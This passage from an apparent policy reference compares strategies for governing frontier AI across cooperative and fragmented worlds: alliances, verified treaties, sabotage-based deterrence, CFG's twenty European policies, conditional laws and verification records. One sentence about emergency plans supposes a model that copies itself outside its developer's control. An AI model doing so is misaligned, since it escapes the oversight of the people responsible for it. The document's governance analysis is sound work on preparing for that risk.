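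A group of allies could share tests, pool incident reports and coordinate chip sales even if relations with China collapsed. Winter and Bullock note that people who want the United States to lead in AI often support such a group. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wants a "tighter alliance of democracies", and Dario Amodei has proposed a coalition that would control the AI supply chain and share the benefits. But an alliance can't restrain Chinese developers directly, and its smaller members would depend on American goodwill. In a cooperative world it could develop methods for others to adopt, though China would be less likely to join if the group had originally formed to contain it.

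A verified global agreement helps most in a cooperative world because it covers both leading powers and reduces the pressure to race. In a fragmented world it may never start, and a government that waits for it has no protection in the meantime. Winter and Bullock think a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development has "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future", and they would oppose one anyway. Their doubt about feasibility applies less to modest agreements, since the United States and China have already agreed in principle to warn each other about incidents.

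Deterrence suits a fragmented world because it relies on threats instead of trust. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a version called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the others through AI. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and extend to strikes on data centres. Deterrence applies to secret state projects that other strategies tend to miss, but it does little to stop criminals or careless companies. It is also dangerous, because governments may not know which projects would provoke an attack, and a strike based on bad intelligence could start a war. In a cooperative world, the threat of sabotage could discourage cheating on an agreement, but it would also give each government a reason to hide its data centres from inspectors.

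The table gives this reference's own comparison.

| Strategy | Cooperative world | Fragmented world | State projects | Private actors | Public licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National rules first | Useful start, but rules may clash | Works on developers within reach | Mostly exempt | Covers those within reach | Voters can change the rules |
| Radical Optionality | Provides experts and evidence, but may delay useful limits | Prepares for surprises, with little power over foreign developers | Some limits on government use | Reports and tests, few hard limits | Public reports and elected oversight, but wide discretion for agencies |
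| Allied group | Develops methods others can adopt, but may put China off | Pools tests and control of chips, but can't restrain China | Perhaps some confidential warnings | Covers members' companies | Members' voters have some say, outsiders none |
| Verified global agreement | Largest possible reduction in risk | Hard to start | Only if it includes them | Covers them through national law | Ratification allows public debate |
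| Deterrence | May punish cheating, but encourages secrecy | Needs no trust, but could cause a war | Main target | Mostly ignores them | Very little, because plans are secret |

Governments can adopt national rules, expand state capacity and run joint tests with allies at the same time, and none of these prevents a later global agreement. Such an agreement is harder to combine with deterrence, because the list of data centres that inspectors need would also identify targets.

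### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, included a much more cooperative future in its scenarios. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations of answers, then discarded the implausible or irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest. One question was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would make a binding agreement to restrict development of the most advanced models. Another was whether AI would make AI research at least three times as fast. CFG considered an arms race unrealistic without that speed-up, so its scenarios do not cover a world in which rivalry intensifies before AI research speeds up.

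CFG's five main futures are Plateau, where progress slows; Big AI, where a few companies dominate; Arms Race, between the United States and China; Diplomacy, where an accident or strong evidence of catastrophic risk leads to international rules; and Takeoff, where AI fully automates its own development. In one version of Diplomacy, cooperation breaks down into an unstable pause while some developers continue in secret.

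CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies for Europe and describes all of them as performing well in all five futures.

| Aim | Policies |
|---|---|
| Build capacity | A unified capital market; faster research agencies; AI experts in government; common rules for deploying AI across the EU; zones with quick permits for data centres; tax systems that can withstand job losses |
| Defend sovereignty | AI-powered cyber defence; high-security data centres; research to protect models against misuse; a stronger position in chip supply; less dependence on others for energy, materials and security; AI education and tools for public debate; European industries as essential AI suppliers |
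| Lead governance | AI safety research; simpler digital regulation; partnerships with countries such as Britain, Japan and India; the EU code of practice as a global baseline; a shared AI laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN; verification technology; joint AI projects on problems such as climate and health |

The selection relied on judgement. Evaluators rated more than 40 candidates for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the futures. They also said how confident they were in each one and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged any candidate for which at least three evaluators saw a serious risk in some future.

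CFG's assessments of individual policies vary more than "performs well in all five" suggests. It considers AI experts in government critical in nearly every future and still valuable in Plateau. Research to protect models against misuse is less urgent in Big AI, where companies already restrict open weights, and tax reform is less urgent in Plateau, where AI replaces fewer workers.

CFG judged only whether these policies would strengthen Europe's position, not whether they would make AI safer. More data centres might strengthen Europe's position in all five futures while adding to the competition between regions. Hiring experts, improving cyber defences, funding safety research and developing verification are more likely to do both. Winter and Bullock also put hiring at the centre of their plan, even though they focus mainly on the United States. Both point to Britain's AI Security Institute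 as a good example, which has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

### Laws that tighten when others join

A government could adopt rules that become stricter if other countries cooperate. For example, it could require frameworks and incident reports now, and make independent tests before release compulsory once other major AI powers adopt the same requirement.

In the earlier example, five developers each have a 2% yearly risk of causing a disaster, which a strict law would halve. Suppose Country A has three developers and Country B has two. If A already has the strict law, B reduces the total risk from 6.8% to 4.9% by passing it too. If A's law takes effect only when B passes one, B reduces the risk from 9.6% to 4.9%. This gives B about two and a half times as much reason to pass the law, but nobody has any protection while B refuses.

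A mixed design partly avoids this drawback. A could immediately reduce the risk at each of its developers to 1.5% and promise to reduce it to 1% when B joins. The total risk would be 8.2% while B stays out, and B could still cut it by 3.3 percentage points by joining. For this to work, B must believe that A will leave its own citizens less safe until B joins. B also needs to know that A's stricter duties will begin as promised, so the law should make the change automatic.

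The choice of trigger can decide whether an agreement ever takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by 55 countries, including enough rich countries to account for 55% of rich countries' 1990 emissions. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list. Several have refused, so it has never taken effect. An AI law that needed both the United States and China would give each a similar veto. Different combinations of countries could meet a trigger based on a share of the world's AI computing, but the United States alone could still block it if the threshold were high.

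Countries can also exchange plans before they agree on limits. Mengesha points out that organisations which disagree about the probability of a disaster can still tell each other how they would respond to one. Rival governments could adapt the proposed registry of emergency plans for this purpose. For example, each could promise to stop using any model that copied itself outside its developer's control, and to warn the other within a day. A plan that includes the reasons for a decision as well as its trigger would help the other side predict the response to an unforeseen case.

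Unilateral steps can help a later agreement if they leave good evidence. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, international inspectors relied on old operating records from its enrichment plants to check how much uranium it had produced.

A government could require its developers to keep tamper-evident logs of large training runs and fingerprints of the resulting models, even if no foreign inspector is allowed to see them yet. If it began in 2027 and joined an agreement in 2030, it could show three years of records instead of asking its rivals to trust its account. The records would not rule out secret runs, and they would be more convincing if specialists from the rival countries had agreed on the format first.

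### Can preparing for fragmentation make it more likely?

A large country's policy can change relations between governments, though scenarios usually treat those relations as outside the policy's control. The Government Office for Science asks policymakers to consider whether their proposals make some futures more likely. This question matters far more for the United States or China than for Britain, which has little influence over how the two behave.

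Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI is expected to do 10 units of harm in a fragmented world and 3 in a cooperative one, and that both worlds are equally likely. The expected harm is 6.5. A new defence reduces the harm in a fragmented world to 7. If the rival's reaction raises the chance of fragmentation to 70%, the expected harm still falls to 5.8, so the defence is worthwhile. If the chance rises above about 88%, the defence increases the expected harm.

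Some preparations give a rival little reason to react. A government that repairs the software in its hospitals is safer whether or not countries cooperate, and no more dangerous to anyone else. Export controls and plans for sabotage give a rival more reason to react, because they work by threatening or weakening the other side. In its proposal on chips, CFG wants Europe to be able to withhold services such as maintenance and software updates for chipmaking machines in gradual steps, because blunter measures could provoke retaliation or encourage customers to find other suppliers.

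High-security data centres are harder to classify. CFG wants European governments to use them for intelligence and defence, but also as neutral places where outside experts could test American and Chinese models. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a testing centre that shared a building with a European military project. Europe could reduce their suspicion by putting the testing centre in a separate building and letting both countries inspect its equipment.

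The US and China agreed on the incident channel during their dispute over chips, which suggests that hostile preparations don't rule out all cooperation. But nobody can observe what they might have agreed to without the dispute. Washington could learn more by offering to relax a particular control if China accepted a specific, verified safety measure. If China refused, the control would stay in place.
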